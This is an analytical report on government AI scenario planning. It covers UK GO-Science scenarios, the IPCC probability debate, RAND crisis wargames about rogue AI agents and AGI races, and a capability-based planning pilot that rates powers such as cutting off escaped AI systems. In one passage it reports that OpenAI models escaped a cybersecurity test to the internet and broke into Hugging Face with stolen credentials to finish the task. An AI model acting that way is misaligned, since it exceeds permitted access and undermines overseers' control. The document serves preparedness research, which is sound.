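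A usable summary of the first British set was public about six months after the expert work began, but the full report took another 18 months. In both countries, turning the material into a finished publication took the longest. A department in a hurry could circulate a short draft to the officials who need it and publish the long version later.

The extra British effort mainly produced supporting evidence and acceptance among departments. GO-Science wrote several pages on each uncertainty, so a sceptical official can look up why the team thought an outcome plausible. With 13 government bodies involved, departments could also start from the same futures instead of arguing over whose to use. GO-Science says departments across government have used the scenarios to test policies, and that demand for them is steady.

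The best-documented example is the Department of Health and Social Care. Its officials extended three existing scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, further into the future and asked what each would mean for patients, staff, the health and care systems, and fairness. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry to find out whether the results were credible, and revised the scenarios accordingly.

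The department assumed that AI would be highly capable because it thought the important questions for health care were how Britain would deploy and govern such AI and whether Britain would profit from it. This assumption saved work but excluded both slow scenarios from the test. If the department plans to replace radiologists and AI then proves less reliable than expected, the three scenarios it used will not have covered that outcome. GO-Science describes the department's method in some detail but does not name a decision that changed as a result. Critics have also pointed out that the scenarios do not specify what a department should build.

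### The climate dispute over probabilities

GO-Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. Climate scientists argued over the same choice a generation earlier. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions without saying how likely each was. Its next assessment used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

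The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001) that policymakers could not judge how seriously to take 5.8°C of warming without some idea of how likely it was. If experts refused to estimate the odds, he argued, people who knew less would make their own guesses.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied the same year in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wrote that natural scientists can base probabilities on repeated measurements, but future emissions depend on decisions people have yet to make, such as whether to use coal, which nobody can measure repeatedly. In their view, assigning a probability to emissions would only present an expert's opinion as if it were a measurement.

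Events soon supported Schneider's prediction about users. Within weeks, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published *Interpretation of high projections for global-mean warming* (2001), which gave a 90 per cent range of 1.7 to 4.9°C of warming. They had to treat the emissions scenarios as equally likely to calculate it. Many researchers later described the highest-emissions scenario in a newer generation of climate scenarios as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in 2020 that this was misleading, because such high emissions had become increasingly implausible.

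#### What equal weights would do to the AI scenarios

Readers of the AI scenarios could easily make the same mistake of treating every scenario as equally likely. One of the five British scenarios has AI surpassing experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, and three of the five Canadian ones have superintelligence by then. An official who weighted them equally would put the chance of an extreme outcome at 20 per cent after reading the British report and 60 per cent after the Canadian one. These figures differ only because the two teams wanted their readers to think about different things.

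The data-centre ministry, with its two-thirds threshold for building everything at once, has a similar problem. Suppose it gives each future equal weight and counts those in which AI progress continues or takes off. Three of GO-Science's five scenarios qualify, which gives 60 per cent and favours the half build. But GO-Science also sorts the scenarios into three trajectories, and two of those qualify, which gives two-thirds, the point at which both plans are worth the same. The ministry's advice would depend on how GO-Science had divided up the futures.

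GO-Science does make some probability judgements, but in words, which readers will interpret differently. In its key findings, it expects a few companies to continue to dominate the most advanced AI. That is hard to reconcile with Open Frontier, in which many companies and countries compete at the top, so a careful reader will conclude that GO-Science considers this part of the scenario unlikely. In the first set, it described superintelligence by 2030 as possible but not likely.

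#### Where a probability makes sense

Grübler and Nakicenovic's argument is strong for the complete stories. Giving Transformation Economy a probability of 15 per cent, for example, would mean very little. GO-Science assumes that the British government does nothing new, which will certainly prove false. It also says the scenarios can overlap and that the real future will contain elements of each, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100 per cent. And a story with six scores and dozens of details is almost certain to be wrong somewhere.

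AI can follow only one of the three capability trajectories to 2030. GO-Science could define each more sharply, ask several groups of forecasters how likely it is, and publish the full range of answers. Forecasts of AGI suggest the range would be wide, but a ministry could still use it to check whether all credible estimates fall on one side of its threshold. Publishing the range would also stop officials from judging likelihood by counting scenarios.

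Contingency planning needs less precise probabilities. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. They do not claim that 5 per cent is the true figure, only that preparation is worthwhile at any credible probability. The argument holds for cheap measures. If a plan costs £20 million and the chance of needing it is 5 per cent, it pays for itself when it would prevent more than £400 million of damage, and an AGI disaster would easily cause more than that. The argument is weaker for measures with large costs of their own, such as halting AI development, because it then matters a great deal whether the chance is 5 or 50 per cent.

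GO-Science was therefore right not to assign a probability to each scenario, but it should have given a range of probabilities for the trajectories. Otherwise, departments that have to base spending on the scenarios will choose their own probabilities, and may not notice they are doing so.

### Experiments on scenarios and judgement

Researchers have tested in controlled studies whether scenarios change what people think, and some of the results give reason for caution. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in *The effect of imagining an event on expectations for the event* (1978) that each group then thought the result it had imagined was more likely, even though the exercise gave them no new information about the candidates.

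Working through scenarios can distort experts' forecasts too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists to work through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. The specialists considered more possibilities, but they raised their estimates for so many outcomes at once that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent.

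Other experiments found benefits. Paul Schoemaker asked business students to estimate uncertain quantities as ranges, and found that they gave wider ranges after working with several scenarios (*Multiple scenario development*, 1993). People usually make such ranges too narrow, so widening them tends to help, although a wider range is not always more accurate. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf compared scenario planning with conventional planning tools in an experiment with management students. They report that scenario planning improved the quality of decisions and made students less likely to change their choice when the same facts were worded differently.

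The study closest to government work is *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (2015), by Shardul Phadnis, Chris Caplice and colleagues. They ran field experiments in which transport specialists judged long-term infrastructure investments before and after using scenarios. On the whole, the specialists' confidence did not change. Their opinion of an investment rose if it did well in the scenario they had used and fell if it did badly. After seeing several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible investments.

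Planners hope for that last effect, which would favour options like the ministry's half build. The evidence is still thin. Most participants were students, the researchers measured opinions soon after the exercise, and none of these studies followed a decision long enough to see whether it turned out better.

The transport experiments also suggest that the choice of scenarios can determine the result. Health officials who read only about futures with highly capable AI will probably view investments that depend on such AI more favourably. Adding Slow Burn to their workshops would take an afternoon. They could also record their preferred option before and after reading the scenarios, so the department would at least know whether the exercise had changed anyone's mind.

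## RAND's two-hour crisis exercises on advanced AI

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players have two hours to work through an imaginary AI emergency and advise the US president. They have to make decisions, whereas officials can read a set of scenarios without making any. Players don't have to prepare, unlike participants in the day-long Canadian workshop.

### Two turns

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator chairs the meeting as the national security adviser. Each player speaks for one department but doesn't have to imitate its head.

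1. An expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis, and answers questions.
2. The players discuss their aims, the options their imaginary staff have prepared and the likely consequences, and recommend a response.
3. A second briefing moves the story on, usually for the worse, and the players advise the president again.
4. They look back at their first recommendation. In some sessions they also consider what the government could have done before the crisis.

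A note-taker records the issues the advice depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they thought someone should already have written. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and publish what recurs.

RAND sets the scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. Players therefore must use the government's current powers and equipment, which makes gaps easier to notice. Smith and colleagues chose crises because they think AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to rely mainly on policy made in advance. They expect policy to develop in response to particular incidents and want officials to think about some of them beforehand.

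### Scale, cost and funding

By autumn 2025 the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven of RAND. Players had spent more than 1,400 hours in them, which works out at 13 or 14 people per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

RAND began the programme on its own initiative and funds it from its own income and donations. Donors have included Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. No department commissioned these exercises, so none has to respond to the results.

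The sessions take little of the players' time. Four runs of Robot Insurgency involved 50 people for two hours each, a total of 100 person-hours, while Exercise Cygnus took up to 2,850 person-days. RAND's staff also have to write the scenario, run the sessions and analyse the notes.

Players can use what they learn immediately, but everyone else has to wait for the report. RAND ran Robot Insurgency over two months starting in spring 2025 and published the results on 22 October. The scenario is set in late 2025 or early 2026, so readers had almost no time to prepare for the imagined crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, published in 2026, covers games going back to April 2025.

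### Robot Insurgency

At the start of Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attacker has taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

All four groups argued about this, because their advice depended on the answer.

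| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent further action, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| An AI agent outside anyone's control | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

The United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to help secure the world's networks. A wrong guess about the source of an attack could therefore do more harm than a delay. Players in every group wanted the government to invest in tracing AI-enabled attacks quickly.

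They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In robustness analysis, these are low-regret measures, although isolating a data centre could be expensive if the suspicion proved wrong.

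A week later in the story, investigators establish that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. At this stage, the players made more specific requests.

| What players wanted | Difficulty they saw |
|---|---|
| Selective shutdown of robots, vehicles and infrastructure | The government doesn't know which systems are most at risk and needs help from their makers, some of them abroad |
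| Rapid analysis of an unfamiliar AI system, including who owns it and whether the attack was an accident | Most of the expertise is in private companies |
| A way to attack the agents | Ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons |
| Secure communications | The agents may already have compromised the telephone and data networks |
| Backups for finance, food and health care | The main systems may be beyond repair |
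| A private channel to Beijing about rogue AI | The two governments would need to build familiarity before a crisis |
| Ways to deter other states from taking advantage | The government would already be busy with the cyberattack |

Players sometimes disagreed about what a plan should contain. When two groups discussed what to tell the public, some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. An official who only added "public messaging plan" to a list of gaps would miss the hardest part of writing one, which is deciding what it should say.

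An incident in July 2026 made the attribution problem less hypothetical. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts how OpenAI's models found a way onto the internet during a cybersecurity test. They then used stolen credentials and previously unknown vulnerabilities to break into Hugging Face, an online community for AI developers, because this helped them complete the test. The incident was far smaller than the one in Robot Insurgency, but the intruder was an AI system rather than a hostile state or a criminal.

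### The time players thought they had

In another scenario, Two Moonshots, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario.

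Players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond, and their estimates of that time depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who believed the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried more about dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

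Everyone in a session received the same briefing, so the story alone can't explain these differences. But beliefs about time may not have caused the advice, because someone who already favoured confronting China might have been readier to believe that time was short. RAND could test this by randomly assigning groups to be told that they had either three months or three years. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game partly about how beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks players take. So far the game has produced initial observations and hypotheses.

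The Cyber Surprise scenario put more direct pressure on players. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions from 2025 in which China has an AI system, LING MAO, that finds and repairs software flaws. American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks as the flaws disappear. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and others hit Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests that Beijing is involved but doesn't prove it.

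Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access before it vanished, and some suggested stealing the system. Several called the situation "use-it-or-lose-it". They favoured these risky actions even though they lacked reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do or how close American systems were to matching it.

RAND's scenario specified that access would disappear, so some of this urgency came from the script. The players also faced no real retaliation. The result is still a useful warning about crises in which a government that waits for better evidence loses the ability to act. A government could decide beforehand who has to confirm that an opportunity is closing, and what evidence that person needs, before the president approves an attack.

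### A longer game about an AI race

RAND writes the second briefing before the players give their first recommendation, so they can't find out whether their advice would have worked. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a game researchers began developing in 2018, players' decisions affect each other. Teams represent governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, competing to develop radically transformative AI.

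*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or between four and five hours each. An independent expert questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had learned.

The facilitators described several recurring patterns:

- Players stole AI models or the secrets behind them in most games.
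- Companies told governments that safety mattered but often gave it low priority internally.
- Companies usually sided with their own country's government, which divided the game into an American and a Chinese bloc.
- Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. When one bloc was losing, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system.
- Disruptions to the supply of chips slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.
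- Governments reacted slowly, and American elections interrupted long-term plans.

Good outcomes almost always required competitors to cooperate, which usually happened only after governments intervened, for example by nationalizing companies. Even then, teams often deceived each other. The facilitators became more worried about a war over AI. They also came to accept that China might "win" the race, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

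A four-hour game can show how one team's sensible move prompts a response from another, which a single meeting of the Principals Committee can't. But the game's rules describe a race, and one of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so frequent races in the results are weak evidence that real governments will race. The findings also come from the recollections of three people who ran the game and had strong views about its subject. The slowness of the American and Chinese teams is more informative, because their players had agreed to spend an afternoon on AI and still struggled to make policy in time.

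Organizers can also use AI to play the opponent. On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran an exercise in which members of two committees of the US House of Representatives defended American transport against an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and later switched to software that the Americans had left undefended.

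The agent made each American choice affect the outcome, an advantage over a fixed second briefing. But it could exploit only the weaknesses in the rules. A result such as three to five days of disruption at the ports reflects the designers' assumptions about what winning a target means as well as the players' decisions.

### What small groups can find

The 50 players in Robot Insurgency included seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had nine junior analysts, two senior analysts and one person from government. Smith and colleagues combine the results, so readers can't tell whether experienced officials gave different advice.

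RAND invited players who worked on AI policy or whose agencies had national security duties, then added others who had shown an interest or whom colleagues recommended. This is a sensible way to find knowledgeable players, but it probably leaves out officials who think AI is a distraction but would have a say in a real crisis.

Even a few groups can be good at finding gaps. If a typical group has a 30 per cent chance of noticing that a certain legal power is missing, the chance that at least one of four groups will notice is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. With ten groups it is 97 per cent. Four groups are much less useful for estimating how common an opinion is. If half of all such groups would ask for a new capability, there is a 6 per cent chance that all four will. Both calculations assume the groups are independent, but in practice they share a script and organizers.

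The robot insurgency happens in every session because RAND wrote it into the scenario, so the exercises are not evidence of how likely one is. Smith and colleagues say they deliberately emphasized the loss of control. A player who leaves convinced that such an attack is coming may be making the same mistake as the people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning and then thought his victory more likely.

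The script also affects which gaps players find. Players told that the agents have spread everywhere will ask for backup systems and weapons. They have less reason to ask how someone could have detected them in the first hour, much as Cygnus skipped the early decisions about containment. The sessions that end by working backwards partly correct this.

#### The designers' reply

Girven says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction. Smith and colleagues add that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter, and that players from varied backgrounds can help identify them. They say they need many more runs before they can judge which policies are best. They also planned to repeat scenarios after giving players some of the capabilities they had lacked, such as a quick way to trace the attack. If the advice hardly changed, investing in attribution would look less worthwhile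 than the first four runs suggested.

This is a good argument for using the exercises to list possible gaps. Officials can check most of these gaps without knowing how likely the crisis is, by asking whether a plan exists and who has the legal power to carry it out. They need to check because players, particularly junior analysts, may not know about existing or classified plans.

The games are harder to defend when RAND turns players' opinions into general conclusions. In its report on economic disruption, RAND concludes from 26 games that the American tax system isn't built for an AI economy. That may be true, but a model of tax revenue would be better evidence than agreement among players. RAND also recommends emergency spending powers that take effect when job losses cross a set threshold, similar to the triggers in an adaptive water plan. The games are a reasonable source for this idea,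 but the government would need labour-market data to set the threshold.

RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from those 26 games, and people then reviewed the results. This makes many sessions easier to handle. However, a tool that looks for common themes could discard an objection that only one player raised, which may be the most valuable remark in an exercise about missing plans.

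#### Gaps that recur

A gap found in one exercise is more convincing when different players also find it in a different scenario. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran RAND's format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior policymakers in each session (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila helped develop the exercises.

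In the story, criminals use an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials have to decide whether to act against its developer, which their own government has backed and promoted. In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download and run, so pressure on the first developer is no longer enough.

The officials had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was and had to rely on its developer. They also lacked an agreed threshold for when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. The American players in Robot Insurgency had also wanted the government to be able to analyse AI systems, and had found the expertise concentrated in companies. Players in two quite different scenarios therefore found the same gap in the government's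 ability to assess AI, although RAND was involved in both exercises.

Some of the gaps matter even if advanced AI never causes a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural pandemic, so a government can justify paying for it without agreeing on AI timelines.

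### Whether governments acted

The most likely place to find an effect of RAND's exercises is the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which Congress created in a defence law enacted on 18 December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) lists the committee's six duties. They include writing a policy for AI systems that approach or achieve AGI, studying where the technology is heading, and preparing defences against adversaries' use of it. The law doesn't mention RAND's exercises, and none of the six duties is to write or rehearse a crisis plan.

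The dates are also evidence against a direct link between the published results and the AGI steering committee. Senator Mike Rounds introduced the bill for the committee on 31 July 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025), and RAND didn't publish its first report on the exercises until 14 October. The exercises could have influenced the bill privately, because RAND invited Pentagon officials to the Robot Insurgency sessions that spring, and its researchers were also urging the government to prepare for a loss of control over AI. But there is no documented connection between the exercises and the committee.

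The committee may not achieve much. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that it has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. The law required the Pentagon to set it up by 1 April 2026, but by 30 June there was no public sign that it had done so.

The CSIS exercise reached lawmakers directly, and its organizers then asked Congress for lasting legislation on sharing information about cyber threats, more money for state and local defences, and funding for further exercises with AI opponents. CSIS builds such opponents, so it has an interest in the last request. It doesn't report that the exercise changed any bill.

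The clearest sign of follow-up comes from an exercise officials ran for themselves. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that after a wargame on AI and cyber operations, General Eubank of US Army Cyber Command listed 19 things to address, none of them a product to buy. The most important was deciding how much risk the Army should accept in letting AI agents act without human approval. Unlike RAND, Eubank had the authority to assign that work to staff.

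## A pilot that turns AI scenarios into a list of government capabilities

A crisis exercise can reveal only the gaps that its scenario tests. In capability-based planning, officials work through a range of scenarios, identify what the government would need to be able to do in each, and prioritise the capabilities that many of the scenarios require. Defence planners developed the approach, and American homeland security officials adopted it. In August 2026, Isaak Mengesha and four colleagues tried it on AI emergencies in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*.

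### From wars to disasters

For nearly four decades from the 1960s, American defence planners designed their forces around one or two detailed war scenarios. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, written for the Pentagon in 2002, Davis calls this a trick that worked only because the Soviet Union was such a large and varied threat that forces able to fight it could handle most others. The trick failed once planners replaced the Soviet Union in their scenarios with Iraq and North Korea.

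Davis wanted planners to think more like aircraft designers, who don't know which routes an airline will fly and so design for a range of loads and conditions. Scenarios still help. For example, a helicopter designer who has considered deserts will allow for dust that wears away the blades. Planners must also work within a budget, so they have to choose between capabilities as well as list them.

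The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied the idea to disasters after a presidential directive in 2003. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), by the audit agency that works for Congress, sets out the steps:

1. The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 scenarios.
2. DHS listed the tasks that each would require and merged them into a catalogue of more than 1,600.
3. With state and local officials, it picked out about 300 critical tasks.
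4. It grouped these into 36 capabilities.

The pandemic scenario, for example, led to tasks such as immunising people and controlling public announcements. By 2007 the catalogue had nearly 4,800 tasks and the list had 37 capabilities. DHS's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) also includes suggested performance measures, such as completing an evacuation within 72 hours of the order when there is advance warning.

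Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks. Some state and local officials questioned this emphasis, and DHS replied that the country had less experience of terrorism than of natural disasters. Mengesha and colleagues say the choice skewed the list towards terrorism, but GAO found that 30 of the original 36 capabilities applied to every kind of emergency. DHS officials estimated that about 80 per cent of the tasks were needed whatever the scenario. The skew was mostly in prevention, where all five capabilities dealt only with terrorism.

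GAO's count can't show what a different set of scenarios would have added. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System* describes how the Obama administration replaced the list in 2011 with one that relied less on scenarios. The new list of 32 capabilities included a separate category for mitigation, which covers work such as reducing a community's long-term vulnerability to disasters. Planners who start from a sudden attack have little reason to think about strengthening buildings years earlier.

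Setting priorities took longer than drawing up the list. GAO later found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) still had no framework for comparing existing capabilities with requirements and deciding where to invest. Another GAO review, reported by the trade publication HSToday, found that states understood their strengths and weaknesses but FEMA had not used their assessments to work out the full national need.

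### How the pilot builds its scenarios

The pilot covers four threat classes. For each, the team chose three questions with two possible answers.

| Threat class | What varies between scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Whether a few actors or many have the AI; whether the harm is tangible; whether AI has begun to improve itself |
| Concentration of power | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether the actor has authority to use AI this way; whether AI acts without human approval |
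| AI-enabled biological threats | Intent; authority; few actors or many |
| AI-enabled cyber threats | Intent; few actors or many; human approval |

Three questions give eight (2³) combinations per class and 32 in all. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another, without explaining the difference. When several candidates fitted the same combination, the team usually chose the most severe one.

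This procedure makes the choice of scenarios easier to inspect than the American procedure does, but the choice still isn't neutral. Each class supplies about a quarter of the scenarios, so a capability that is useful only against biological threats can score no more than about 25 per cent, however vital it is against them. A government that thinks a biological attack is the most urgent danger would need to give the biological scenarios more weight.

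### Rating a capability

Mengesha and colleagues define a capability as an action on a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system. They list 65 capabilities, covering 11 kinds of target. A rater makes up to five judgements about each capability in each scenario.

| Criterion | Judgement | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? | Yes or no |
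| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the crisis? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
| Externalities | How much harm would using it cause? | 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe) |

The answers can depend on when the government acts. Suppose an unreleased AI system copies itself to rented servers. Cutting it off after an hour might stop it, but doing so after a week might only disrupt the hospitals that share those servers. Raters therefore divide each scenario into stages and look for the earliest stage at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the action could reach its target.

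Raters also assume that the government has none of the capabilities that normally come earlier in the response and all of those that come later. This makes ratings easier to compare, but a high score for detecting an escaped system means only that detection would help if the government could also contain the system.

### From ratings to priorities

A decision rule turns the ratings into a ranking. Each rule sets conditions, and a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets them.

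| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable; effectiveness at least 2; externalities no more than 2 |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness 3; externalities no more than 2 |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness at least 2; externalities 1 |
| Load-bearing | Necessary; effectiveness at least 2 |
| Worst-case | Necessary; effectiveness at least 2; scenario threatens human existence |

None of the rules uses the "deployable" judgement, which instead shows what a government would have to prepare in advance.

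The next table applies two of the rules to cutting off a deployed AI system. The scenarios and ratings are invented. Severity runs from 1 (a national crisis) to 3 (a threat to human existence).

| Invented scenario | Necessary | Effectiveness | Externalities | Severity | No-regret | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spreads across servers that hospitals use | Yes | 3 | 3 | 3 | Fails | Passes |
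| AI directs sabotage from one data centre | Yes | 3 | 2 | 3 | Passes | Passes |
| Faulty AI agent disrupts payments | No | 2 | 1 | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| Criminals use AI against the power grid | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 | Passes | Fails |
| Chatbot has already leaked dangerous instructions | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| AI-designed virus is already spreading | Not applicable | – | – | 2 | Fails | Fails |

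The cut-off passes the no-regret rule in three of the six scenarios and the worst-case rule in two. Suppose that naming a lead department in advance passes the no-regret rule in five scenarios and the worst-case rule in one. A government following the no-regret rule would name the department first, while one following the worst-case rule would start with the cut-off.

With so few scenarios, small changes in judgement can change the scores a lot. If another rater thought the hospitals could cope and lowered the externalities in the first row to 2, the cut-off's no-regret score would rise to 67 per cent. The paper also gives a broader definition of a worst case that includes global catastrophes with a severity of 2, and under that definition the cut-off would score 50 per cent instead of 33.

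### What the pilot found

The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The same people had built the scenarios and collected the capabilities. They call the results preliminary and say they didn't have time to do more ratings.

Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most rules. But under the decisive-only rule, cutting off deployed AI systems ranked first, meeting the conditions in 32 per cent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions met them in just 4 per cent. Coordination was often useful, but it seldom changed the course of a crisis by itself.

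A government that doubts the most extreme scenarios could still have a use for the power to cut off deployed AI systems. The paper presents this and three other cut-offs (of computing power, models and infrastructure) as insurance that only the worst cases require, but its figures don't quite support that. Cutting off deployed systems was decisive in 32 per cent of scenarios, which is nine if there were 28, and the team classified only seven as existential. At least two of the nine were therefore not classified as existential. Those may have been national crises or cyber attacks, whose severity the team did not score.

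Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. The paper concludes that a government with only some of these capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". If each of 12 capabilities worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work at once only 28 per cent of the time.

That conclusion is too strong, though, because a capability could count as indispensable while being only partly effective, and a partial response might still save lives. The count also depends on how finely planners divide capabilities. Treating the four kinds of cut-off as one would have shortened the list from 13 entries to ten. The American lists have the same problem. *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* matches each of DHS's 37 capabilities to one on the newer list, but a few don't fit neatly.

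The team also estimated the gap between the capabilities the scenarios required and those a government could provide without preparation. The gap was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, but 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyber threats. The difference is plausible, since governments already have public health laboratories and cyber security agencies. But the team rated an imaginary competent government, so the figures don't show what Britain or any other country can do.

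Finally, the team compared its scenarios with the five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030*. Every scenario fitted at least two of them, which the team takes as evidence that the capabilities are worthwhile under the British government's own view of the future. But only about 14 per cent fitted Slow Burn, so a department that expects slow progress could reasonably say that most of the scenarios don't apply to it.

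### Whether the agreement would survive independent raters

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if most rules continue to give similar rankings, a government could act before settling how much risk it will accept. The rules agree partly because four of the five count any effectiveness rating of 2 or more. A capability rated 2 in 20 scenarios and 3 in none could do well under all four, but would score zero under the decisive-only rule, which is the one that changed the order.

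The rules also draw on the same ratings, so agreement between them does not show that different raters would agree. If the team overestimated the value of coordination, the mistake would raise coordination's score in several columns at once. New raters might produce a different ranking, and most of the rules might still agree with one another about it.

A better test would give the same scenarios and capabilities to separate panels, including officials who have managed emergencies and people who doubt that AI poses extreme risks. If the rankings varied more between panels than between rules, the government would need to settle the disagreement about effectiveness before relying on the list. Another panel should build its own scenarios, since agreement about the existing ones wouldn't show that they were the right ones.

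Rating 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would take one person about 300 hours, at ten minutes for each of the 1,820 combinations. The team proposes splitting the work between experts, with some overlap to check consistency. It also tried using language models as raters, but says researchers must first compare the models' judgements with those of experts. In a smaller precedent, von Winterfeldt and Mayank's *A Methodology for a Qualitative Assessment of Target Capabilities of the Department* assessed all 37 DHS capabilities against a single scenario, a bomb attack.

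A government can take the pilot's least expensive steps before this work is finished. These are to name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and check its contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators. Both steps would help in many emergencies, and the case for them doesn't depend on precise ratings. The case for building a system to shut down data centres depends much more on the ratings, because the system would be expensive and could harm people who rely on those centres.

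### Testing AI policies by computer

The pilot rates each capability separately, so its ratings can't show how a crisis would unfold if a government detected it quickly but contained it slowly. A computer model could show this, and analysts could run it with many different assumptions, as in the Colorado study. This is called exploratory modelling. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the Colorado team's method, Robust Decision Making, to the mix of munitions that American forces should hold.

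Some researchers have proposed doing the same for AI policy. One idea is an open-source model that think tanks could adapt to their own questions, perhaps with help from a specialist consultancy. Analysts would use it to test proposed policies in tens of thousands of futures. Sharing one model would save work, but organisations that relied on it could all miss the same danger.

So far, researchers have built only parts of such a system. General-purpose software can already generate the futures and search the results. Other models estimate when AI will reach a given level or examine races between developers. None of these tools is an accepted way to calculate how a government's AI policy would affect security, employment and the pace of development together.

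The Colorado team started with a trusted river model based on decades of measurements. AI researchers have no comparable record of governments shutting down escaped AI systems or of rival countries responding to limits on computing power. Companies and governments also change their behaviour in response to policy, and people disagree about how to weigh faster growth against a small risk of catastrophe.

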